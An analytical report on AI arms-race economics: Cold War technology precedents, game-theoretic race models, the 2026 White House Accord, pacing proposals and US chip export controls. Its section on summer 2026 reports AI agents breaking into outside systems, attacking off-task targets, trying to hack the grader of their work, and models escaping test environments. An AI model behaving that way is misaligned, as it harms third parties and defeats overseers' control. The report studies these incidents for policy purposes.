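### Three technologies from the Cold War

People who think military money helps usually mention integrated circuits, the internet and GPS. All three came out of a real arms race, but the armed forces played a different part in each.

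Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, in 1958 and 1959. Their companies paid for the work, while the Air Force funded a rival approach called molecular electronics, which failed. The government mattered much more as a buyer. By the economist John Tilton's count, it bought every integrated circuit made in the United States in 1962, mainly for the Minuteman II missile and NASA's Apollo spacecraft. The circuits cost about $50 each that year. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37 percent. Makers of computers, and later of pocket calculators, could afford the chips. The public gained because a commercial market took over from the military one within about ten years.

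The ARPANET began in 1969, when the Pentagon's research agency paid to connect computers at four universities and laboratories so that researchers could share them. The work was not secret, and engineers published their technical rules for anyone to comment on. In 1983 the network switched to TCP/IP, an open set of rules that let any other network join, and the armed forces moved their traffic to a separate network. Most people still could not use it. The National Science Foundation, which ran the main civilian network from the mid-1980s, restricted commercial traffic until the early 1990s. Without open standards and the lifting of that restriction, the ARPANET might have remained a tool for a few thousand researchers.

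The US military paid for nearly all of GPS and still runs the satellites. It began the programme in 1973 to guide its forces and weapons. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. But the Pentagon made the civilian signal less accurate so that enemies could not aim with it. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight with no change to the satellites.

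Supporters of military research remember these three technologies because they succeeded. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on machine intelligence, including a driverless vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. It paid for some useful work on computer hardware but came nowhere near its main goals, and few people now cite it as a model.

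Still, the integrated circuit comes close to disproving the strict claim that military competition always prevents useful civilian digital technology. It was cheap, safe and on sale in much of the world while the United States and the Soviet Union were still adding warheads. People who hold the strict view now have to argue that AI is different from earlier digital technology, and they may be right about its dangers.

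### Civilian AI during the present rivalry

AI has also brought civilian benefits while the United States and China compete. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure these benefits, and some also find harm.

- **Breast cancer.** In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. Results from January 2026 also showed 12 percent fewer cancers appearing between screenings, though the trial could establish only that AI was no worse on this measure.
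- **Colonoscopy.** At four Polish centres, doctors who had become used to AI got worse without it. They found precancerous growths in 22 percent of unaided examinations, down from 28 percent before the AI arrived. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed too.
- **Drug discovery.** Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. A trial of this size can't show whether patients live longer.
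- **Education.** In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, six weeks of after-school sessions with an AI tutor raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for so short a programme. But in a Turkish experiment published in 2025, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than others once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.
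- **Driverless cars.** Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on the same roads, by the company's own analysis.

Military demand played no visible part in the work on cancer, drugs or tutoring. Companies and universities built these systems to sell something or to answer a scientific question, and many of the systems run on a type of chip that Nvidia first developed for video games. The Pentagon did pay for much of the early academic research on AI, but that was decades ago.

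Driverless cars are an exception. Congress wanted a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to drive themselves by 2015, so the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, held races for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Google hired several of the leading competitors for the project that became Waymo, which now offers driverless taxis to the public. The Army missed its target.

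DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, is a more recent success. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. DARPA wanted the systems to protect hospitals and water companies as well as military networks, and had the finalists release them as open-source software. Civilians could use this military-funded technology almost at once because DARPA had planned for that from the start.

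This record is hard to reconcile with the strict version, if the present competition counts as an arms race at all. It proves little against the weaker version, because nobody knows how many more cancers doctors would have found, or how much better the tutors would be, if the two countries had cooperated for the past decade.

### When the army is only one customer

The Cold War is a doubtful guide to AI because the US government funded about two thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s and now funds about a fifth. A few companies spend far more on AI than the armed forces do, and the armed forces mostly buy or adapt what those companies have already made.

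Early military purchases matter less for AI than they did for integrated circuits. Companies that made the circuits in 1962 had no other customer who would pay $50 for one, whereas companies that train large AI models today have millions of customers, and a military contract will hardly change their costs. Armies can still create a market for things that few civilians want yet, such as drones that navigate without GPS or a radio link, which rescue teams and farmers may eventually use.

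The estimate by Moretti and colleagues also stops making sense at this scale. If companies spend four times as much on research as the government does, their 2019 figure means that each extra public dollar draws in about $1.70 of private money (0.43 × 4). If companies spend 50 times as much, it gives more than $21, an implausible effect for a modest Pentagon programme. The estimate comes from industries where public money was a substantial part of total research spending, which is no longer true of AI.

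For the same reason, the armed forces are unlikely to leave civilian AI short of money. They are more likely to leave it short of chips, electricity or people with rare skills, such as testing whether an AI system is safe. If the factories that make advanced chips are fully booked, or a town has only enough electricity for one more data centre, a military project can delay a civilian one even if both have plenty of money.

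Knowledge may also flow from civilians to the military. During the Cold War, civilians gained when the government released its secrets, but companies make most of the discoveries in AI, and civilians could lose if governments began to treat those discoveries as military secrets. Military competition could then harm civilian AI while adding almost nothing to the defence budget, and studies of research spending would not detect the harm.

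The armed forces could help civilians most by paying for research that companies neglect. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that this means basic research, preferably at universities and with few restrictions on publishing. Research on keeping AI reliable when an opponent tries to fool it would qualify, since hospitals need this too. But armed forces under pressure from a rival tend to fund whatever will be ready soonest.

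### What would settle the question for AI

Economists could test whether military money helps civilian technology by comparing companies and researchers that win military AI contracts with similar ones that narrowly miss out, before and after the award. The money is helping if the winners go on to release more civilian products and publish more than the others, and it is crowding out civilian work if they publish less and their best people stop working on civilian problems. The comparison would have to run for well over five years, because a build-up like those of the Cold War would appear to help civilian work at first.

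Congress may soon provide a test of whether military money helps or starves civilian technology. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group will probably not get most of the money the Pentagon requested for it, for reasons that have nothing to do with civilian AI. Some companies will have hired people expecting that money. If those people move to civilian robotics and the field speeds up, the military programme would have been holding it back. If the companies close and civilian robotics slows down too, the money would have helped.

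Such a study would also need information that governments seldom publish, including which contracts restrict publication and how often military chip orders get priority. Effects on productivity will take longer to appear. In the American data since 1948, productivity gains from civilian research became clear only 8 to 15 years after Congress approved the money. If AI research follows the same pattern, the effects of the 2027 budget will show up between about 2035 and 2042.

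## Whether racing makes developers and governments less careful

A well-funded technology can still harm people if its makers release it too early. Testing takes time, and a developer in a race may be tempted to cut it short for fear that a rival will get ahead. Governments face a similar temptation when they write safety rules. Economists have modelled how strong the temptation is, and the events of 2026 are a rough test of their models.

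### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presented the first well-known model of such a race. It appeared in a journal in 2016.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a set maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

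The maximum µ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions adds only 1 to a score that can reach 10, so it seldom changes who wins. If µ is one half, a team with no precautions always beats a team with complete safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

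In one example, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, µ is 2 and e is 1. In the first case, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent. But its AI then works only nine times out of ten, so its overall chance of success falls to just over 49 percent. Both teams therefore choose complete safety.

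If each team knows its own capability, a weak team can see that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. With these numbers, each team's best safety level is half its capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team has to consider that the weaker one could drop every precaution and score 1.2. To match that score, the stronger team can keep its safety level no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

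In the table's general formulas, n is the number of teams, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's margin over the second team. Safety levels cannot go above 1.

| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Risk with capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 70% | 42% |

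Lower enmity (e) makes the race safer. If e falls from 1 to one half, the average risk is 19 percent when teams know only their own capabilities and 23 percent when they know everyone's. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams and e at 1, the average risk is at least 60 percent whatever the teams know.

As an exception, adding teams lowers the average risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capabilities. At µ = 10, the average risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

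### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

A leader that knows its rival is close behind will give up precautions to stay ahead. One that knows it has a large lead can be completely safe, but close races are common enough that this knowledge raises the average risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true knowledge that does harm. Knowing rivals' capabilities doesn't always raise the risk, however. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = ½, the risk is 42 percent if both teams know each other's capabilities and 56 percent if each knows only its own.

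If the result held generally, it would be a reason to keep AI companies from learning about each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies develop AI and can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

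If companies keep their newest capabilities secret until release, a company that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead before its rival notices. A longer delay before release allows a larger lead and makes breaking the understanding more tempting, so secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain.

The two results differ because the teams in the older model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. Real AI companies release new systems every few months and watch their competitors closely, so the newer model better matches how they compete now. The older model may fit a final sprint in which nobody has time to react. What companies disclose also matters. If an inspector confirms that a company has taken its precautions without revealing how capable its unreleased systems are, that should not cause the harm Armstrong and colleagues describe.

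### When rivals stay careful

Companies that care only about profit will sometimes slow down without any government telling them to. Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both do better at the slower pace if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year, because that risk outweighs the growth they give up.

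Even when companies share an interest in going slowly, they may still race, because each might do better by racing alone for a while. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the payoff table for two states with a racing cost of 3. When it is high enough, only restraint is stable. These companies count only their own lost profits, so companies that also cared about the public would hold back more readily.

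More competitors can also make each company less careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe and delays AGI. In their model, as the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

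Once the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's summary of the research, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

With fewer companies than that, giving each one more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because companies spend more on safety as well as on speed. Limits on computing power could therefore make a market with few companies more dangerous. A company that can convincingly commit to more safety leads its rivals to slow down, and a cautious public project can do the same. So competition harms safety least when it is between a few well-funded companies that can make believable promises about safety.

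*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached a different result a year earlier. In its model, players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold, and crossing it threatens all of them. The most reckless player determines how far everyone goes. Adding a second competitor creates the danger, but adding more reduces the recklessness. Modellers thus agree that two rivals are more dangerous than one, but not on whether five are more dangerous than two. That disagreement matters for the many companies competing, but hardly at all for a contest between the United States and China.

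Researchers also disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when a developer deploys AGI. The loss is the same for every developer, so it cancels out when a developer compares deploying with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a large enough danger rules out permanent racing.

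Whether racing makes a developer less careful depends mainly on whether its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely. If someone else will deploy the same dangerous system next month, holding back does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so the developer has only the rewards of winning to consider. If the leader has one rival, and that rival would also slow down, restraint removes much of the danger. A company in a crowded market is closer to the first situation, and a government with a single serious competitor is closer to the second, provided it can get its own companies to comply.

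All of this is theory, and evidence from real decisions is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in a game risk much less than executives or ministers do. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the plan to make AI safer by giving democracies a large lead. The leader may have time to be careful, but the side it leaves behind has more reason to take risks, and an accident there could harm everyone.

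### The race as an argument against regulation

Governments set the rules that developers of frontier models must follow. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He leaves aside whether there is a race and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if there were one. He finds that it would only if three things were true: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards improves national security.

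He counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so there is little point in permanently giving up safety for a lead that disappears within a year. But the same fact can worry a government considering new rules, because a small lead is easy to lose.

His evidence on how rules affect competitiveness comes largely from environmental regulation, where researchers have found only small effects. The comparison works for light requirements such as reporting accidents, but less well for a rule that delays a model by six months, which may be the developer's whole lead.

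He is most convincing on security. A model without safeguards can help a country's enemies as well as its friends, first with propaganda and cyberattacks and later, perhaps, with biological weapons. If developers then build AGI that nobody can control, it won't matter which country they live in.

American politicians have used the race as an argument against regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He later asked Congress to override those laws without creating any new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

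Lawmakers did not always accept the argument. The Senate removed the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1. California, where most of the leading American companies have their headquarters, passed a law in September 2025 that requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that December.

Fear of foreign attacks has even led the federal government to examine AI more closely. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that provides for classified tests of AI models and a clearinghouse for information on cyber threats, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models accompanies the order. In September a coalition of advocacy groups complained that the scheme was confidential and asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re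 Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In this case, rivalry between states led to more testing, but citizens can't check it.

China fits Abiri's title less well than the United States does. Since 2023 its government has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, and since September 2025 it has also required them to label AI-generated text, images and video. It did this while pushing AI into every part of its economy, so a government in a race can still regulate. But these rules mostly serve censorship, consumer protection and public order. They don't require developers to show that they can keep control of a powerful model, and few leading Chinese developers publish the results of safety tests.

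The European Union isn't competing with China or the United States for military supremacy in AI, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the strictest parts of the EU's AI law by up to 16 months, largely to help European companies compete. Worry about economic competitiveness can therefore weaken safety rules without an arms race. The same worry may explain some of what Washington did in the name of beating China. Abiri himself thinks the argument persists because companies want fewer rules and politicians like simple stories.

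### The summer of 2026 and the pacing plan

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei says they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

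Other companies had similar but less serious problems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a test in which a model got out of its intended environment.

These incidents are good evidence that safety had fallen behind capability, since companies had built agents that they could not reliably keep to their tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about why. The most relevant evidence is a New York Times report, summarised by Basu, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The race models predict this, but executives can also ignore warnings because they are overconfident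 or think the warnings are wrong.

Amodei's response was the three-step plan he published in September.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
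2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. They need their governments' help, because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time, whereas they can from current ones. He thinks delay also does harm, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

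According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported pacing, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to make it possible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect this, because a company that would like to slow down but can't do so alone has a selfish reason to want a rule that binds its competitors. Critics see a different selfish reason, that such rules could protect today's leading companies from new ones.

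### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, designs the chips. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out, "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies made four commitments:

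- to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems;
- to have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same controls;
- to have an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

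They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The accord concerns how carefully companies work but does not limit how fast they go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much that omission matters. In the model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety and research into more capable AI. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint profits,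 it lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions, not forecasts. The model is useful for comparing policies. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk from racing would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because companies would cancel out part of the gain by racing faster. With a common limit on the speed of research as well, the risk would be 4 percent. Audits under the accord could therefore do some good, but most of the benefit would come from the limit on research speed.

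Restraint by one company also has a limited effect. If one of Gan's three companies cuts its research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if applied to all three. Milder restraint may not slow rivals at all, and can even lead them to speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what each company would keep anyway.

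### Anthropic's proposals and the race to the top

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also add the missing limits on speed, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people in control. The law would include a broader power to control the pace of frontier AI development. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that it had taken first steps towards following the whole framework voluntarily.

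Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more careful, through what he calls a "race to the top". When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect.

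This is plausible for precautions that outsiders can see and that take little time. It is less likely to work for a long delay, since an engineer who admires caution may still prefer the company with the best model. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence, and he accepts that the opposite pressure is "very real". On the day of the accord, OpenAI was presenting more independent AI agents and reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value of over $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety.

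### Whether slowing down helps China

The usual objection to the pacing plan is that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited. Because Chinese developers publish less about safety, a less careful developer might end up leading. Amodei's rule that democracies should slow only by as much as they lead is meant to prevent this, though critics such as Leavy reject even that rule.

The critics are right that a slower leader lets its rival catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh's model of restraint depends on this. In the model, the company that is behind always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits. Once the two are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both pause, then move only as fast as that research does, because either would lose everything in a disaster. The outcome therefore depends on what China would do after catching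 up. Its leaders would have their own reasons to slow down if they thought racing was as dangerous as Amodei does, but they would take the lead if they thought the danger was exaggerated.

Americans could also keep benefiting from AI if frontier development slowed. A company that spends less computing power on research can use more of it to serve customers, as happens under Gan's common limit. More people could then use existing models in offices and hospitals, though better models would arrive later. It is uncertain whether the public would gain overall, because Gan's model doesn't include prices or the value of delayed cures.

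Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026), a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, argues that regulators can correct an overly strict rule but may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous system. That is a good reason to accept some unnecessary delay, but it won't persuade someone who thinks falling behind China would be just as hard to undo. People who disagree about pacing mostly disagree about whether moving too fast or too slowly is the mistake that can't be reversed.

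### Companies or countries

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that safety has fallen behind capability, but rivalry between states may not be the reason. Making powerful AI safe may be harder than making it powerful, in which case a developer with no competitors would also have trouble. Companies competing for customers and investors would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

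Gan's model contains only companies, no states, and the companies race to a 75 percent risk of catastrophe because they accept delay only when it reduces risk a lot. Under a common limit, another month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the sum of the monthly risks by a quarter of a percentage point. A racing company waits only if the cut is at least 8.3 points. Half a point of the difference arises because each company ignores the danger it imposes on the others, and the other 7.5 points come from the commercial reward for arriving early.

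Gan chose the strength of that prize to make the companies race as fast as the scenario assumed, so the result shows that commercial rivalry could explain the haste without help from governments, but it does not measure what drives real companies. The result is also less clear when the danger is smaller, because if racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the prize accounts for 44 percent of the extra risk from racing, down from 65 percent. Both shares are averages, because the prize and the ignored danger reinforce each other and the prize's share depends on which is removed first.

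In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were trying to get a good grade, and the executives who dismissed warnings were running a company with several American competitors. Nothing in the accounts of the incident points to China. State rivalry is much easier to see in what happened afterwards. A few days after the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on safety. Amodei, who wants a speed limit more than any other head of a leading company, would make its duration depend on China's position.

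Commercial competition therefore causes most of the haste, while competition between states makes it harder to agree on a common rule that would reduce that haste. Ending the arms race would not make companies careful, but it would remove the best argument against requiring them to be.

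## Whether rivalry keeps AI from the rest of the world

An arms race could keep even carefully built AI from reaching most countries, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) expects that it will. UNDP's *Silicon states* describes governments investing in chips and their own "sovereign" AI, while many developing countries still lack the electricity, internet connections and skills to use AI well. UNDP would prefer countries to develop AI together, as UN members proposed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact.

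### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Countries with nearly 80 percent of the world's people share the other 18 percent, so the United States has more than 70 times as much per person as those countries. Only 32 countries have data centres suited to developing advanced AI, and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

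A country without data centres can still use AI, because computing power is easy to rent across borders. A student in Nairobi who asks a chatbot for help may be using a machine in Virginia. But poor countries rent very little. The table combines figures from the World Bank's *Compute* on the capacity of data centres that rent out space, as of June 2025, and on estimated foreign purchases of American cloud computing in 2023.

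| Countries by income | Share of data-centre capacity | Share of American cloud exports |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle | 18% | 14% |
| Lower-middle | 5% | 2% |
| Low | less than 0.1% | 0% |

AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 percent of them live in developing countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, though that group includes China and India. In some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, while in many of the poorest only about one in 20 do.

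The World Bank attributes the gap to high start-up costs, poor electricity supply, weak local demand and a shortage of people who understand cloud computing. Those problems would remain even if the United States and China settled their differences, and none of the figures above shows that an arms race caused the gap. To find the effects of rivalry itself, one has to look at what governments did because of it, most importantly export controls.

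### How export controls reach third countries

Under American export controls, a company needs a licence to send chips above a certain rating to particular countries or customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillion operations a chip does per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. That includes almost every advanced AI chip, so a Taiwanese factory can't avoid the rules by shipping straight to China.

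The first of these controls, in October 2022, targeted China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to most of the world in the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in a middle tier that included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. The rule was largely meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Companies and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

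The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repeals and replaces the AI Diffusion Rule. It also adds two controls that matter for third countries.

The first concerns data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to these data centres, and centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips, compared with hundreds of thousands in the largest data centres. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

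The second requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which together have about 600 million people. None of them is an adversary of the United States, and Thailand is a treaty ally. BIS chose them because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will go on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need the licence, provided that someone reports the shipments. A Brazilian university or a Malaysian cloud company therefore needs Washington's permission to get chips that an American cloud company can use in the same country without a licence.

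This exemption makes it hard to say that the rule keeps AI out of the five countries. American companies can build as much computing capacity there as before and rent it to local customers. The rule does make it harder for Brazilians or Malaysians to own the machines. BIS also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials say they still want the whole world to adopt American technology. The rule is compatible with that aim if other countries are meant to adopt the technology by renting it.

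### The security case and the smuggling

BIS argues that anyone with enough computing power can train models that help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and that it matters little whether the chips are in China or in a foreign data centre that a Chinese company uses remotely. The Cairo Review essay objects that no Chinese firm with military links would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. That is probably right about running a military system, but it is less convincing about training, because a civilian company can train a general model abroad and its country's army can later install a copy at home.

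Good evidence supports the concern about smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the difference as a sign of smuggling, though mismatched customs records can have other causes. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace other restricted chips to Chinese universities and to an importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth.

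Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power diverted to China at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Anthropic, which wants a lasting American lead in computing power, had warned that China would use any delay to the AI Diffusion Rule to smuggle chips through third countries.

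So the five countries were chosen for a reason. But most of the people the precaution harms did not smuggle anything, and that harm is a result of the rivalry even if the precaution is justified.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

China has much less computing power than it would have bought in an open market. Huawei, its leading chip designer, produces only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that this share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

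The effect on Chinese models is much smaller. Estimates of how far they trail American models at the end of 2026 range from 3 percent in performance to nine months in time. China has a seventh of America's share of computing power, and would be further behind if nothing else mattered. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by training more efficiently, using smuggled chips, and training their models on the answers of American ones. The controls seem to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve. The six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although low prices are part of the reason.

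On the present evidence, the export controls have given the United States a large advantage in the quantity of AI chips and a modest one in their quality. Critics say that the controls have created a competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that when the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, official exports paused and Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the second-largest supplier moves up whenever the largest one leaves, and Huawei's total output is still far below what Nvidia could have sold.

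### What tension has done to scientists

Rivalry also affects access to knowledge. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024) reviews research on this, including the worry that broken ties between the two countries will slow innovation everywhere.

AlShebli and colleagues, whom Heeks and He cite for this worry, examined more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers. Among similar papers, those that Americans and Chinese wrote together had more impact than those either group wrote without the other. Joint papers were fairly rare. The strongest scientists may be the ones who find partners abroad, so working together may not explain all of the extra impact.

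*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about causation. It uses CVs and publication records to compare how the careers of ethnically Chinese students and scientists changed with how others' careers changed as US-China relations worsened.

- Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States.
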